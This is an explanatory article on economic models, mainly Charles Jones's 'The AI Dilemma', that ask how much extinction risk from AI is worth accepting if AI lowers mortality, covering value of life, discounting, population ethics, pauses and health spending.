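# Mortality reduction and life extension as benefits of faster AI

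## Why longer lives change the argument about AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up medical research enough to lower death rates and lengthen lives. Many researchers think that advanced AI could also cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. The debate is about how much of this risk longer lives would justify, and whether developing AI more slowly and safely would lead to more deaths.

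How much extinction risk is worth accepting for powerful AI depends heavily on whether longer lives count among its benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones modelled a society that can adopt a powerful AI but faces a one-time chance of extinction if it does. On one common set of economic assumptions, that society should accept a risk of up to about 5% in return for economic growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 29%. Jones offers these numbers as illustrations, because some of the quantities behind them cannot be measured precisely.

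In economic models like this one, existential risk means the chance that everyone dies. The term also covers events that permanently ruin humanity's prospects when it is used in the wider literature.

### How many people die, and of what

The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), and the UN projects 8.3 billion for July 2026 (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026). About 63 million people died in 2025, according to UN-based figures in Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023).

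The latest data on causes of death cover 2023. *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, estimates 61 million deaths that year. Ten causes account for 33 million of them. The table's numbers come from the WHO fact sheet, except those for the last three causes, which come from Nairametrics' *WHO says these 10 diseases claimed 33 million lives in one year* (2026).

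| Cause | Deaths in 2023 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease (narrowed heart arteries) | 9.5 |
| Stroke | 6.8 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 |
| Lower respiratory infections | 2.7 |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 2.0 |
| Cancers of the windpipe, bronchi and lungs | 1.8 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 1.7 |
| Kidney diseases | 1.6 |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 1.5 |

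Noncommunicable diseases, which generally do not pass from person to person, caused 74% of all deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000, according to ETV Bharat's *Global Life Expectancy Has Returned Close To Pre-Covid Levels, Says WHO* (2026). AI would therefore have to help with chronic illness to lower the world's death rate by much.

In low-income countries, by contrast, seven of the ten leading causes of death are still communicable, and medicine can already prevent or treat several of them. Clean water, handwashing and rotavirus vaccine prevent much diarrhoeal disease. The United Nations estimates that more spending on cheap existing treatments would save millions of lives over the next decade. Preventing these deaths depends more on delivering existing treatments than on discovering new ones, so a faster research tool would not be enough by itself.

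Most people who die are adults. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates that 60.1 million people died in 2023, give or take about a million. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* reports that 4.67 million of them were children under five and 872,000 were aged five to fourteen, together about 9% of the total. Deaths are also shifting towards the oldest ages. People aged 80 or over made up 17% of deaths in 1995, and the United Nations projects that they will make up more than half by the late 2050s.

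Writers on AI often cite deaths per day instead of per year, with figures ranging from 150,000 to 170,000. The lower figure is close to WHO's count for 2019, which was 55.4 million deaths, or about 152,000 a day, as reported in the World Economic Forum's *These were the leading causes of death worldwide in 2019* (2020). The higher figure is close to the UN's for 2024, which is 62.39 million deaths, or 170,463 a day, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024). The 2025 edition gives 172,975 a day.

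WHO's own total for 2023 works out at 167,000 deaths a day, so most of the gap arises because the older figure is out of date, though revisions to the estimates may also play a part. The choice of source matters less, because the three international counts for 2023 range from about 165,000 to 169,000 a day. The toll will probably keep rising as the population grows and ages. The UN projects 122.9 million deaths in 2100, even though it also projects that life expectancy will rise.

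All these figures count deaths from every cause, so they are an upper limit on the lives that could be lost to a day's delay in a medical advance. The actual number depends on how many of those deaths the advance would have prevented.

### Mortality rates and life expectancy

A mortality rate, written m, is the share of people who die in a year, in the whole population or at a given age. Life expectancy is the average number of years a person would live if a given set of mortality rates held throughout life. When the rate is the same at every age, life expectancy is 1/m. Jones compares a mortality rate of 1%, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, with a rate of 0.5%, which gives 200.

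If people had a constant 1% chance of death each year, they would live 100 years on average, but their lifespans would vary widely, with about 37% reaching their hundredth birthday and about 5% living past 300. Real lifespans don't follow this pattern, because the risk of death climbs steeply through adulthood.

The formula also gives the wrong answer when applied to the world's actual death rate. Some 62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people is a rate of 0.76%, which would imply a life expectancy of about 130 years. The United Nations puts the real figure at 73.3. The overall rate, which demographers call the crude death rate, is this low because many people were born in recent decades and have not yet reached the ages at which most deaths happen. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) explains that two countries can have the same mortality at each age but different crude rates, with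 the older population having the higher one.

Halving the death rate doubles the average lifespan in a model where the risk of death is the same at every age. In a real population the risk rises with age, so halving it at every age postpones death by some years but does not double the lifespan.

### What a longer life is worth

Economists use money to compare longer lives with other goods. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists estimate largely from how people weigh pay against danger when choosing jobs. VSL measures what people will pay for small cuts in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for their lives.

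Jones divides a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American by the 40 years that person has left, which values each year of life at $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times annual consumption. Jones writes this multiple as v(c), where c is consumption.

A year of life can be worth more than its consumption because the first dollars, which buy food and shelter, do far more good than the last ones. The risk aversion coefficient, γ, determines how quickly extra dollars lose value. When γ is above 1, utility in the standard models is bounded, meaning that well-being has a ceiling however much people consume. With γ = 2 and consumption, c, measured so that today's American average is 1, Jones's formula for a year's well-being becomes 7 − 1/c. Well-being is then 6 today, 6.5 with twice the consumption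 and 6.9 with ten times as much, and it approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit.

Unlimited riches therefore improve a year of life by a sixth, while a second century of life at today's living standard adds as much well-being as the first. This is the main reason enormous wealth hardly changes a model's conclusion about AI risk but lower mortality changes it a great deal.

A second century of life also arrives late, so its value depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a model lowers the weight of future welfare. At 1% a year, a year of well-being a century from now counts for about 37% of one today; at 3%, it counts for about 5%. Jones notes that extending lives from 100 to 200 years is worth rather little under heavy discounting and a great deal under light discounting. The rate also affects how much weight a model gives to the loss from extinction, because most of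 what extinction would destroy lies in the future too.

The risk cutoff, δ\*, is the one-time existential risk above which using the AI lowers expected welfare in a given model. Suppose welfare is 100 without the AI, 125 with it if all goes well, and zero if everyone dies. A 20% risk then gives an expected welfare of 0.8 × 125 = 100, the same as without the AI, so the cutoff is 20%. The 5% and 29% figures are cutoffs of this kind, not estimates of how dangerous AI is, so a high cutoff is not evidence that the risk is low.

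### Whose lives count

A cutoff also depends on whose welfare is counted. A total-utilitarian planner is an imagined decision-maker who maximises the summed welfare of everyone who lives, including people not yet born. Someone who holds a person-affecting view judges a choice by its effects on particular people, in this debate usually those alive now.

The total-utilitarian and person-affecting views can lead to very different conclusions because future births matter only on the first. Ritchie and Mathieu give 132 million births for 2025. If that number held for a thousand years, 132 billion people would be born, about sixteen times the present population. For a total-utilitarian planner who does not discount the future, extinction today would be bad mostly because it would prevent those lives. The person-affecting view leaves them out and compares the danger that AI poses to the roughly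 eight billion people alive now with the extra years it might give them. Nearly all of those people will otherwise die within a century or so.

The total view does not always favour caution, because future people would also enjoy the longer lives. Jones's planner adds up the discounted well-being of everyone alive at each date, including people born later, so his 29% is a total-utilitarian figure. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post that works through his equations, adopts the same total-utilitarian standpoint.

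Jones's model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that giving weight to this feeling could lower the cutoffs.

### Four claims that need different evidence

The case for fast AI on medical grounds usually arrives as a single argument, but it contains four claims:

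1. AI will improve medicine.
2. More capable AI will improve it more.
3. Slowing AI delays those improvements.
4. The improvements justify a given level of existential risk.

Jones's discussion of mortality mixes prediction with assumption. He mentions AI already at work on protein folding, drug discovery and reading images, then writes that an AI able to raise growth to 10% "would surely create innovations that also reduce mortality". He then halves the death rate in his model and calculates a cutoff. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he says only that AI "might also cure cancer and heart disease". The model can't show whether "might" or "surely" is right, because the lower death rate is one of its inputs.

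Clinical trials can test whether AI improves medicine by comparing patients whose doctors use an AI system with patients whose doctors do not. The track record of AI systems used in science also provides evidence. Good results would show that particular systems help particular patients, but not that a much more powerful system could halve mortality.

To assess the claim about more capable AI, it helps to compare narrow scientific AI, which is built for one scientific task such as predicting protein structures, with general AI, which can do most intellectual work, including planning and carrying out research. If narrow systems could deliver most of the cures, society could have much of the medical benefit without the dangers particular to general AI, and the higher cutoff would be a much weaker argument for building general AI. Forecasts of AI-driven cures are also relevant to this claim,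 as are life tables, which record the chance of dying at each age. Demographers can use these tables to work out how many years a given cure would add, allowing for the fact that a person who survives heart disease will later die of something else.

In this debate, the harm from slowing AI means the deaths and lost life-years that earlier medical advances would have avoided. Records of past medical delays can help estimate it. The harm also depends on what holds medicine back. If trials, approval and delivery set the pace, pausing AI development for a year would delay cures by less than a year. Jones's cutoffs don't show how much harm a pause would do, because his model compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it, not with adopting it after a five-year pause. He says it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered.

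Economic models, studies of the value of a statistical life (VSL) and moral argument help determine whether the gains justify the risk. The models use assumptions to calculate a cutoff, the highest extinction risk worth accepting, and the VSL studies estimate the monetary value of a year of life. Moral argument is needed to decide whose lives count and whether anyone may take such a gamble on behalf of everyone else. The decision also requires an estimate of the actual danger, which none of these sources provides. If the only choice were to build the AI now or never, a society with a cutoff of 29% should refuse an AI that carries a 35% risk of extinction, and a society with a cutoff of 5% should accept one that carries a 1% risk. When waiting is possible, the second society might still do better to delay if a few years of safety work would lower the 1% risk.

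## Economic models in which AI lowers the death rate

Jones's 2023 working paper, later published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), contains two models. The cutoffs of 5% and 29% come from the more elaborate one. The simpler model leaves out mortality but shows why wealth alone justifies so little risk.

In the simple model, a society decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a growth rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Jones shows that the society should stop when

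v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. If the AI brings 10% growth and 1% risk a year, the society should run it until a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year. Today the multiple is about six.

How rich people must become before six turns into ten depends on the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into well-being. Jones uses a standard one:

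u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

He sets the utility of being dead at zero, so the constant ū has to be large enough to make life better than death. When γ is above 1, the other term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, which makes ū the ceiling on well-being. To express a year of life in years of consumption, Jones divides u(c) by c times the value of one extra unit of consumption, u′(c). The result is

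v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

With γ = 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1, which is 6 at today's consumption (c = 1) and reaches 10 once consumption has grown 57%. At 10% growth that takes four and a half years, and the extinction risk over that time adds up to about 4%. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), well-being has no ceiling, and v(c) rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v(c) reaches 10. In this case the society runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

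The result also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should never switch the AI on, even with γ = 1. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

### Adding births and deaths

The more elaborate model doesn't require a guess about the danger, because Jones solves for the one-time risk cutoff, δ\*, instead. He measures welfare as

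U = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) Nₜ u(cₜ) dt

In words: take the number of people alive at each future date (Nₜ), multiply it by the well-being of each person, shrink the result at the discount rate ρ, and add up all the dates. Consumption grows at a constant rate g. The population grows at the birth rate b minus the mortality rate m. When γ is above 1, the integral has an exact solution:

U(g, m) = N₀ū/(ρ − b + m) − [N₀c₀^(1−γ)/(γ − 1)] × 1/(ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)

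The first term is the welfare of a society that lives at the ceiling from the start. The second is the shortfall, the welfare people miss because they are too poor to reach the ceiling. Mortality appears in both terms, but growth appears only in the shortfall, so it can at most eliminate the shortfall.

The cutoff then follows from this equation, in which the subscript 0 marks the world without AI:

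U(g₀, m₀) = (1 − δ\*) U(g_ai, m_ai)

### One cutoff worked by hand

Jones starts from v(c) = 6, growth of 2% and a mortality rate of 1%, and he sets ρ − b at 1%. A successful AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality to 0.5%. With γ = 2, and with today's population and consumption both set to 1, the formula becomes

U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

| Scenario | Ceiling term | Shortfall | Welfare | Cutoff |
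|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 350.0 | 25.0 | 325.0 | |
| Faster growth only | 350.0 | 8.3 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Lower mortality only | 466.7 | 28.6 | 438.1 | 25.8% |
| Both | 466.7 | 8.7 | 458.0 | 29.0% |

Each cutoff is 1 minus 325 divided by the welfare in that row. Without AI, welfare is 325 and the shortfall is 25, so growth can add at most 25. In Jones's extreme case, a singularity that makes consumption infinite at once, the cutoff rises only to 7.1%. Halving mortality adds 117 to the ceiling term.

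Jones's table has no column for lower mortality alone, but the same formula gives the cutoffs for that case at other values of γ.

| γ | Faster growth only | Lower mortality only | Both | Singularity only | Singularity and lower mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

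The growth column falls from 35% to 2% as γ rises, because a higher γ leaves less room for life to improve. Well-being today is 6 in every row, but its ceiling is 106 when γ is 1.01, 7 when it is 2 and 6.5 when it is 3. The mortality column hardly changes, so economists who disagree about γ will disagree greatly about how much risk higher incomes can justify but very little about how much risk a halved death rate can justify.

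In the model, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking to get a singularity if γ is 1 or below. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values above 1.

One objection that applies to the whole table is that new products may raise the ceiling. Tom Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), which summarises and extends Jones's work, attributes this point to the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with unlimited money today can buy medicines and devices that nobody could buy a thousand years ago. If AI lifted the ceiling from 7 to 8 in the γ = 2 case, faster growth alone would justify a 17% risk instead of 4.9%. The sharp contrast between wealth and longevity therefore depends on AI making people richer without greatly expanding what money can buy.

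### Why mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units"

Jones attributes the mortality result to lower mortality and existential risk being "in the same units", while consumption has to be converted into utility, which has a ceiling. Markus’ Academy, a Princeton series of economics talks, summarized the trade-off in his 2023 lecture as "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption".

The algebra makes the remark exact. Suppose well-being per person stays constant, as it nearly does close to the ceiling. Welfare is then proportional to 1/(ρ − b + m), and the cutoff becomes

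δ\* = 1 − (ρ − b + m_ai)/(ρ − b + m₀) = 1 − 0.015/0.02 = 25%

The result does not depend on consumption, γ or the value of a year of life. Someone who values a life-year at $100,000 gets the same 25% as someone who values it at $500,000, because both the potential loss and the potential gain are measured in years of life.

The formula also has a simpler form, (m₀ − m_ai)/(ρ − b + m₀). With Jones's numbers, this means multiplying the cut in yearly mortality by 50, because the discounted future is worth 50 years at today's rate. AI cuts yearly mortality by half a percentage point, which is therefore equivalent to a one-time risk of 25 percentage points. The exact figure for lower mortality alone is slightly higher, at 25.8%, because consumption still grows at 2% a year and people are better off in the added years.

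An AI that cut mortality by only a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would justify a 5% risk. Jones also assumes that mortality is certain to halve as soon as the AI is adopted. If the AI had an even chance of halving it, the cutoff would fall from 25% to about 14%. If the halving were certain but came 20 years after adoption, the cutoff would be about 18%. Halving mortality would also lengthen real lifespans by much less than the doubling in the model.

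### Why patience raises the cutoff

In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less extinction risk if AI leaves mortality unchanged, because extinction would destroy that future, but accepts more if AI halves mortality. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, so that the birth rate exceeds the discount rate by 0.45 percentage points, and recalculates the cutoffs for a singularity. With no change in mortality, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% when γ = 3. With mortality halved, it rises from 30.4% to 91.2% when γ = 2 and from 26.9% to 91.0% when γ = 3.

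Jones's formula gives the same pattern when the AI brings 10% growth instead of a singularity, here with γ = 2:

| ρ − b | Faster growth only | Faster growth and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.7% | 17.8% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 0% | 3.5% | 52.1% |
| −0.45% | 2.4% | 91.2% |

This happens because the denominator, ρ − b + m, acts as the effective discount rate on the whole future. When ρ − b is −0.45%, that rate is 0.55% a year without the AI and 0.05% with it. The future with AI is therefore worth about eleven times as much as the future without it, so a one-in-eleven chance of reaching it is about as good as the status quo. If ρ − b fell to −0.5%, the value of adopting the AI would be infinite, while the value of declining it would still be finite.

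This result is weaker than it looks. The cutoff exceeds 90% only in a narrow band where the effective rate with AI is almost zero, and a slightly different rate changes it a lot. At a rate of −0.25%, the mortality formula gives a cutoff of 67%. The result also depends on how the half-point cut in mortality affects population size.

### Longer lives or more people

Jones's welfare formula uses only the difference between the birth rate and the death rate. An AI that raised the birth rate by half a percentage point, without changing the age at which anyone died, would therefore give the same 29.0% figure as one that halved mortality. The formula takes a total-utilitarian view, in which a year of life counts the same whether it goes to someone already alive or to someone new.

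With a fixed birth rate, lower mortality permanently raises population growth. An extra half a percentage point of growth per year makes the population twelve times larger after 500 years than it would otherwise have been. A patient planner gives those extra people nearly full weight, which is why the cutoff exceeds 90%.

Jones raises this concern himself and answers it with a different example. Suppose N babies arrive each year, everyone lives for exactly LE years, and the planner doesn't discount. Welfare in a typical year is then

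W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

Doubling life expectancy doubles welfare, so the planner should accept a risk of up to 50%. Jones concludes that the fixed birth rate isn't important to his result. The example does show that the risk cutoff can be large without permanent population growth, although 50% is well below 91%. But the population in the example still doubles, because when people live twice as long, twice as many are alive at once.

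The whole longevity gain disappears if births fall as lives lengthen, so that the population follows the same path with or without AI. In Jones's formula, b then drops by the same half a percentage point as m, so the denominator stays at 2% and the cutoff returns to 4.9%. For this planner, one person living 200 years is no better than two people living 100 years each, one after the other.

The 29% cutoff can still be justified under different assumptions. The model requires only that ρ − b equal 1%, so b could be zero and ρ could be 1%. Nₜ would then count only people alive today, and the planner would add up their utility over the rest of their lives. Those people gain from lower mortality whatever happens to births, and the cutoff is still 29.0%. If they did not discount their own future at all, the cutoff would be 52%, and it could be higher only if they valued later years more than earlier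 ones. The 25–30% range is therefore fairly secure for someone who counts only existing people. For a total utilitarian, it depends on AI leading to more people. Cutoffs above 90% are possible only if the planner counts future births.

Houlden's post also describes a version of the model in which people discount their own later years at one rate and the planner discounts later generations at another. If people discount their own lives at 1% a year, an AI that brings a singularity and raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of up to 25%. The slides for Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, report that people will take risks of about 25% to halve mortality even if the social discount rate falls to zero. The jump past 90% seems to come largely from using a single rate for people's own later years and for later generations.

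Houlden also shows that, on the total view, each percentage point of population growth the AI causes offsets a percentage point of extinction risk in the simple model. If the AI adds people at 1% a year and the extinction risk is also 1% a year, running the AI for another year never lowers expected welfare. He compares this to a well-known problem with maximising expected value. A planner who does so will keep accepting coin tosses between extinction and slightly more than doubling total welfare, although a long enough series of tosses almost certainly ends in extinction.

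### Ten per cent of people, or a 10% chance of everyone

Jones's slides summarize the argument about units in one line: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." This is right for an individual, because in the simple model the chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two risks.

In Jones's model, the death of 10% of people is equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because the survivors go on having children at the same rate per head and the population is 10% smaller at every later date. For a real society the two differ, because survivors could have more children and restore the population, which would be impossible after extinction.

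The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner develop this point in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025). They build a model in which people are impatient partly because they may die and partly because humanity may end. Reproduction can offset at least part of the effect of individual mortality, because parents who care about their children have a stake in a future they won't see. Extinction removes the children too, and the risk of it increases impatience in every scenario Growiec and Prettner consider. Their later paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), adds other researchers' argument that natural selection should favour more aversion to a risk that strikes everyone together than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately.

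Jones doesn't say how much treating the risks unequally would lower his cutoffs, but his formula allows a rough estimate. If a planner counts extinction as twice as bad as the loss of welfare it causes, the 29.0% cutoff falls to 14.5%. If the planner counts it as ten times as bad, the cutoff falls to 2.9%. The model doesn't determine which multiple is right.

### What a pause would be worth

Jones leaves safety work out of his calculation, and he writes that cutoffs like his apply once the risk can't be lowered any further. Houlden extends Jones's simple model to try to quantify the effect of waiting. He spreads the extinction risk over the years the AI runs and adds 2% annual growth in the years it doesn't. Ordinary growth weakens the case for AI, because a society that declines AI still gets richer. In the near-logarithmic case, the best running time drops from 37 years to 15. The effect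 is small when AI growth is very fast, since 2% a year adds little to a society that AI has already made rich.

He then considers a six-month pause that lowers the AI's yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with growth of 30% a year once the AI is running. The pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause achieves the larger risk reduction. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future. In the other cases the pause lowers welfare by about 0.4%, because growth arrives later.

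Houlden also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original post, he reported that a pause was best only if the risk fell fast and either γ or the discount rate was low. On 14 August 2025 he added a correction explaining that his code had settled on local optima rather than the best overall solutions. With the corrected code, a pause is best for some further settings. He left the old table in place, so it isn't reliable evidence that pauses are rarely best. The correction doesn't mention the six-month results. Houlden warns against taking any of the numbers literally.

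His extension includes no reduction in mortality, so a pause delays wealth but causes no additional deaths. Jones's mortality model can add those deaths. In each year of waiting, people face a 1% chance of dying instead of 0.5%. If the AI's extinction risk is already small, a one-year pause has to cut that risk by about 0.5 percentage points to make up for the deaths, or by about 0.65 points if the planner also counts the lost growth (with γ = 2).

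Suppose the AI carries a 10% risk today, and safety research lowers the risk by a tenth of its remaining value each year. The first year of waiting removes about one percentage point, which is more than enough to justify the delay. By the same arithmetic, the society should wait about six years before adopting the AI, until the risk has fallen to a little over 5%. If the choice were now or never, it would adopt the AI at once, because the risk is below its cutoff of 29%. If safety research made no progress, waiting would only lead to more deaths.

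### Models since 2024

In a follow-up paper, Jones estimates how much to spend on making AI safer. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per capita. In his simulations, the risk before any safety spending ranges from 0% to 2%, the effectiveness of that spending varies widely, and people care only about themselves. The best level of spending averages about 8% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs because the risk is too small or the spending too ineffective. The model includes higher incomes and the risk of death from AI but not medical gains, so it doesn't show how those gains would change the decision to adopt AI.

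Growiec and Prettner weigh much faster growth after an AI takeover against the risk of extinction, across a range of discount rates and attitudes to risk. They conclude that a planner with bounded utility would pay heavily to reduce the risk and might prefer to forgo the technology if some risk remained. This agrees with Jones's growth-only column, but a large mortality gain overturned this kind of conclusion in his model. They also question the use of γ. In models of this type, this single number determines both how people spread consumption over time and how much existential risk humanity should bear, and nobody has shown that the two are linked. The problem affects the growth cutoffs much more than the mortality cutoffs, which barely depend on γ.

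A more recent model, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), centers on longer lives. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation that could add many healthy years, and asks what timing would be best for people who already exist.

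## Why richer and longer-lived societies should accept less risk

The models in which a large risk is worth taking for longer lives also imply that people should become more careful as they get richer. A society that is already rich and long-lived gains less from further growth and loses more in a catastrophe. Jones developed this idea long before he wrote about AI and first used it to explain why Americans spend so much on health care.

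### Why health takes a growing share of income

Health's share of American spending rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Jones and the economist Robert Hall argue that as people grow richer, extra purchases such as a third car add less to each year of life, so they spend a larger share of their income on gaining extra years. Hall and Jones consider the usual explanation, that medicine invented expensive new treatments, incomplete, because nobody has to use a treatment just because it exists, and the share rose in almost every rich country, whatever its insurance system.

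In the simplest version of their model, a person divides income between consumption, c, and health spending, h. Health spending buys a longer life, and lifetime well-being is the number of years lived times the well-being of each year. The best division satisfies

h/c = η_h/η_c

where η_h is the percentage rise in life expectancy from 1% more health spending, and η_c is the percentage rise in a year's well-being from 1% more consumption. With γ = 2 and Jones's later figures for the value of life, η_c is about 0.17 at today's American average and 0.08 once consumption has doubled. If medicine kept its power to lengthen life, the best ratio of health spending to other consumption would more than double over the same period.

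Medicine also loses some of its effect as spending rises. Hall and Jones estimate that 1% more health spending improves survival by 0.25% to 0.40% among the very young and the middle-aged, but by only 0.04% at the oldest ages. If nobody could live past 100 at any price, health spending would eventually stop rising. The best share of income to spend on health therefore depends on whether consumption loses its value faster than medicine loses its effect. It does when γ = 2, so the share rises, but when γ is close to 1 the share slowly declines.

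In most of their projections, the best US health share exceeds 30% by 2050, with a range of 23% to 45%. An earlier working paper by Hall and Jones put it at 33%. Jones's later summary of his research, *Life and Growth*, gives the actual share as "more than 17 percent" of GDP, though that figure is some years old and uses a slightly different total. The gap doesn't refute the model, which calculates what a country should spend to maximise welfare, not what it will spend. But it does make the projection weak evidence of how much people value survival.

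A high value of life is hard to reconcile with Hall and Jones's model unless Americans spend much too little on health. In their main projection, Hall and Jones value a statistical life at $3 million in 2000. If they raise the value to $5 million, the optimal health share of spending for 2000 is 28%, almost twice what Americans spent. Jones uses $10 million in his AI paper, though rising prices and incomes since 2000 explain part of the difference.

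This spending is projected to raise life expectancy only modestly, from 76.9 years in 2000 to about 81.5 in 2050. If a rich country should devote a third of its resources to gains of that size, an AI that halved mortality would be extremely valuable to it. The same preferences would also make it reluctant to risk the years its people already have.

### When new ideas can kill

Jones (2016) applies the argument to technology in *Life and Growth*. Some inventions save lives and others threaten them. The paper's 2013 draft begins with what Jones calls a "Russian roulette" model of growth.

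Each generation, represented by one person, decides whether to do research. With a small probability π, the research causes a disaster that kills that person. Otherwise it raises consumption by a proportion ḡ. To a close approximation, research is worth the risk as long as

ḡ > [π/(1 − π)] × v(c)

where v(c) is again the value of a period of life as a multiple of consumption. If γ is below 1, Jones's version of v(c) stays constant as people get richer. Research that is worth the risk at the start then remains worth it forever, and growth continues apart from an occasional disaster. If γ is above 1, v(c) rises without limit, so at some level of consumption society should stop doing research.

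Growth should also end when γ equals 1, but the wait may be extremely long. Suppose research raises consumption by 2% and carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster. Under the formula, research should stop when a year of life is worth about twenty times yearly consumption. If it is worth six times yearly consumption in the United States today, a society would reach that point when it is about three times as rich as the United States is now if γ is 2, but roughly a million times as rich if γ is 1.

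Jones then adds research that saves lives. Scientists and workers can produce either ordinary consumption goods or life-saving goods, such as vaccines, airbags and pollution filters. A 1% increase in life-saving goods per person lowers the mortality rate by β%. As this economy grows, fewer deaths remain to be prevented, but each death becomes a greater loss relative to consumption. The best path depends on which of these changes is faster.

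| Condition | Where scientists and workers should go | Long-run consumption growth |
|---|---|---|
| γ > 1 + β | Increasingly into saving lives | Slower than it could be |
| γ = 1 + β | A constant share in each sector | As fast as possible |
| γ < 1 + β | Increasingly into consumption goods | As fast as possible |

Between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted US mortality fell by 1.2% a year while real health spending rose by 4.1% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of about 0.29. This is probably too high, because the calculation attributes the whole fall in mortality to health spending. Hall and Jones's estimates for people aged 20 to 80 range from 0.10 to 0.25. On these numbers, any γ above about 1.3 puts society in the first row of the table.

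The slowdown in consumption growth can be large. For γ between 1.5 and 2 and β between 0.10 and 0.25, Jones calculates that consumption should grow at 33% to 79% of the fastest possible rate. Total output doesn't slow down in the long run, because it includes life-saving goods. In one numerical example, GDP per person eventually grows at 3.2% a year while consumption of other goods grows at 1.3%.

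In the roulette model, every new idea brings a new risk, so only ending growth removes the danger, whereas in the second model the danger is ordinary mortality, which better technology lowers. Advanced AI could resemble both, since the same system might cure diseases and cause a disaster. Jones considers adding life-saving research to a version of the roulette model and expects that consumption growth should still fall to zero if γ is high enough and growth keeps creating the danger.

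### The cutoffs after AI has succeeded

Suppose a society has adopted a powerful AI and survived. Its people are richer and their mortality rate has halved. A new technology would then raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, again with a one-time risk of extinction. Jones's formula from the AI paper gives these cutoffs, with γ = 2 and his main discount rate.

| Situation before the new gamble | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Cutoff for faster growth |
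|---|---|---|
| Today's consumption and mortality | 6 | 4.9% |
| Mortality halved | 6 | 4.3% |
| Consumption doubled | 13 | 2.4% |
| Mortality halved and consumption doubled | 13 | 2.1% |
| Mortality halved and consumption ten times higher | 69 | 0.4% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that growth has fallen back to 2% by the time the new technology arrives. If growth were still 10% in the society with doubled consumption and halved mortality, even instant infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 0.9%.

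Wealth accounts for most of the decline in acceptable risk. Doubling consumption halves the gap between utility and its ceiling, so faster growth has half as much left to add. Longer lives have a smaller effect because they increase both the gain and the loss. People have more years to enjoy faster growth, which raises the gain by 19%, but extinction would destroy 35% more welfare.

The same calculation applies to differences between people today. For someone who consumes half the American average, the cutoff for faster growth is 10% instead of 4.9%. Jones points out that people in poor countries, and poorer people in rich ones, should be more willing to accept risk from AI than the well-off. The countries that build the most powerful AI may therefore be more cautious than many of the people who would gain most from the wealth it creates.

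A second halving of mortality would also justify less risk than the first. Near the utility ceiling, cutting the rate from 1% to 0.5% justifies a 25% risk. Cutting it again to 0.25% justifies about 17%, and halving it once more justifies 10%.

The cutoffs fall because each halving of mortality prevents fewer deaths than the one before. For a given cut in mortality, people who live longer are more willing to take risks, because each survivor has more years ahead to enjoy. A cut of a quarter of a percentage point justifies a 12.5% risk when mortality is 1% and a 17% risk when it is 0.5%. Longer-lived societies should therefore accept less risk for money or for another halving of mortality, but not for every medical gain.

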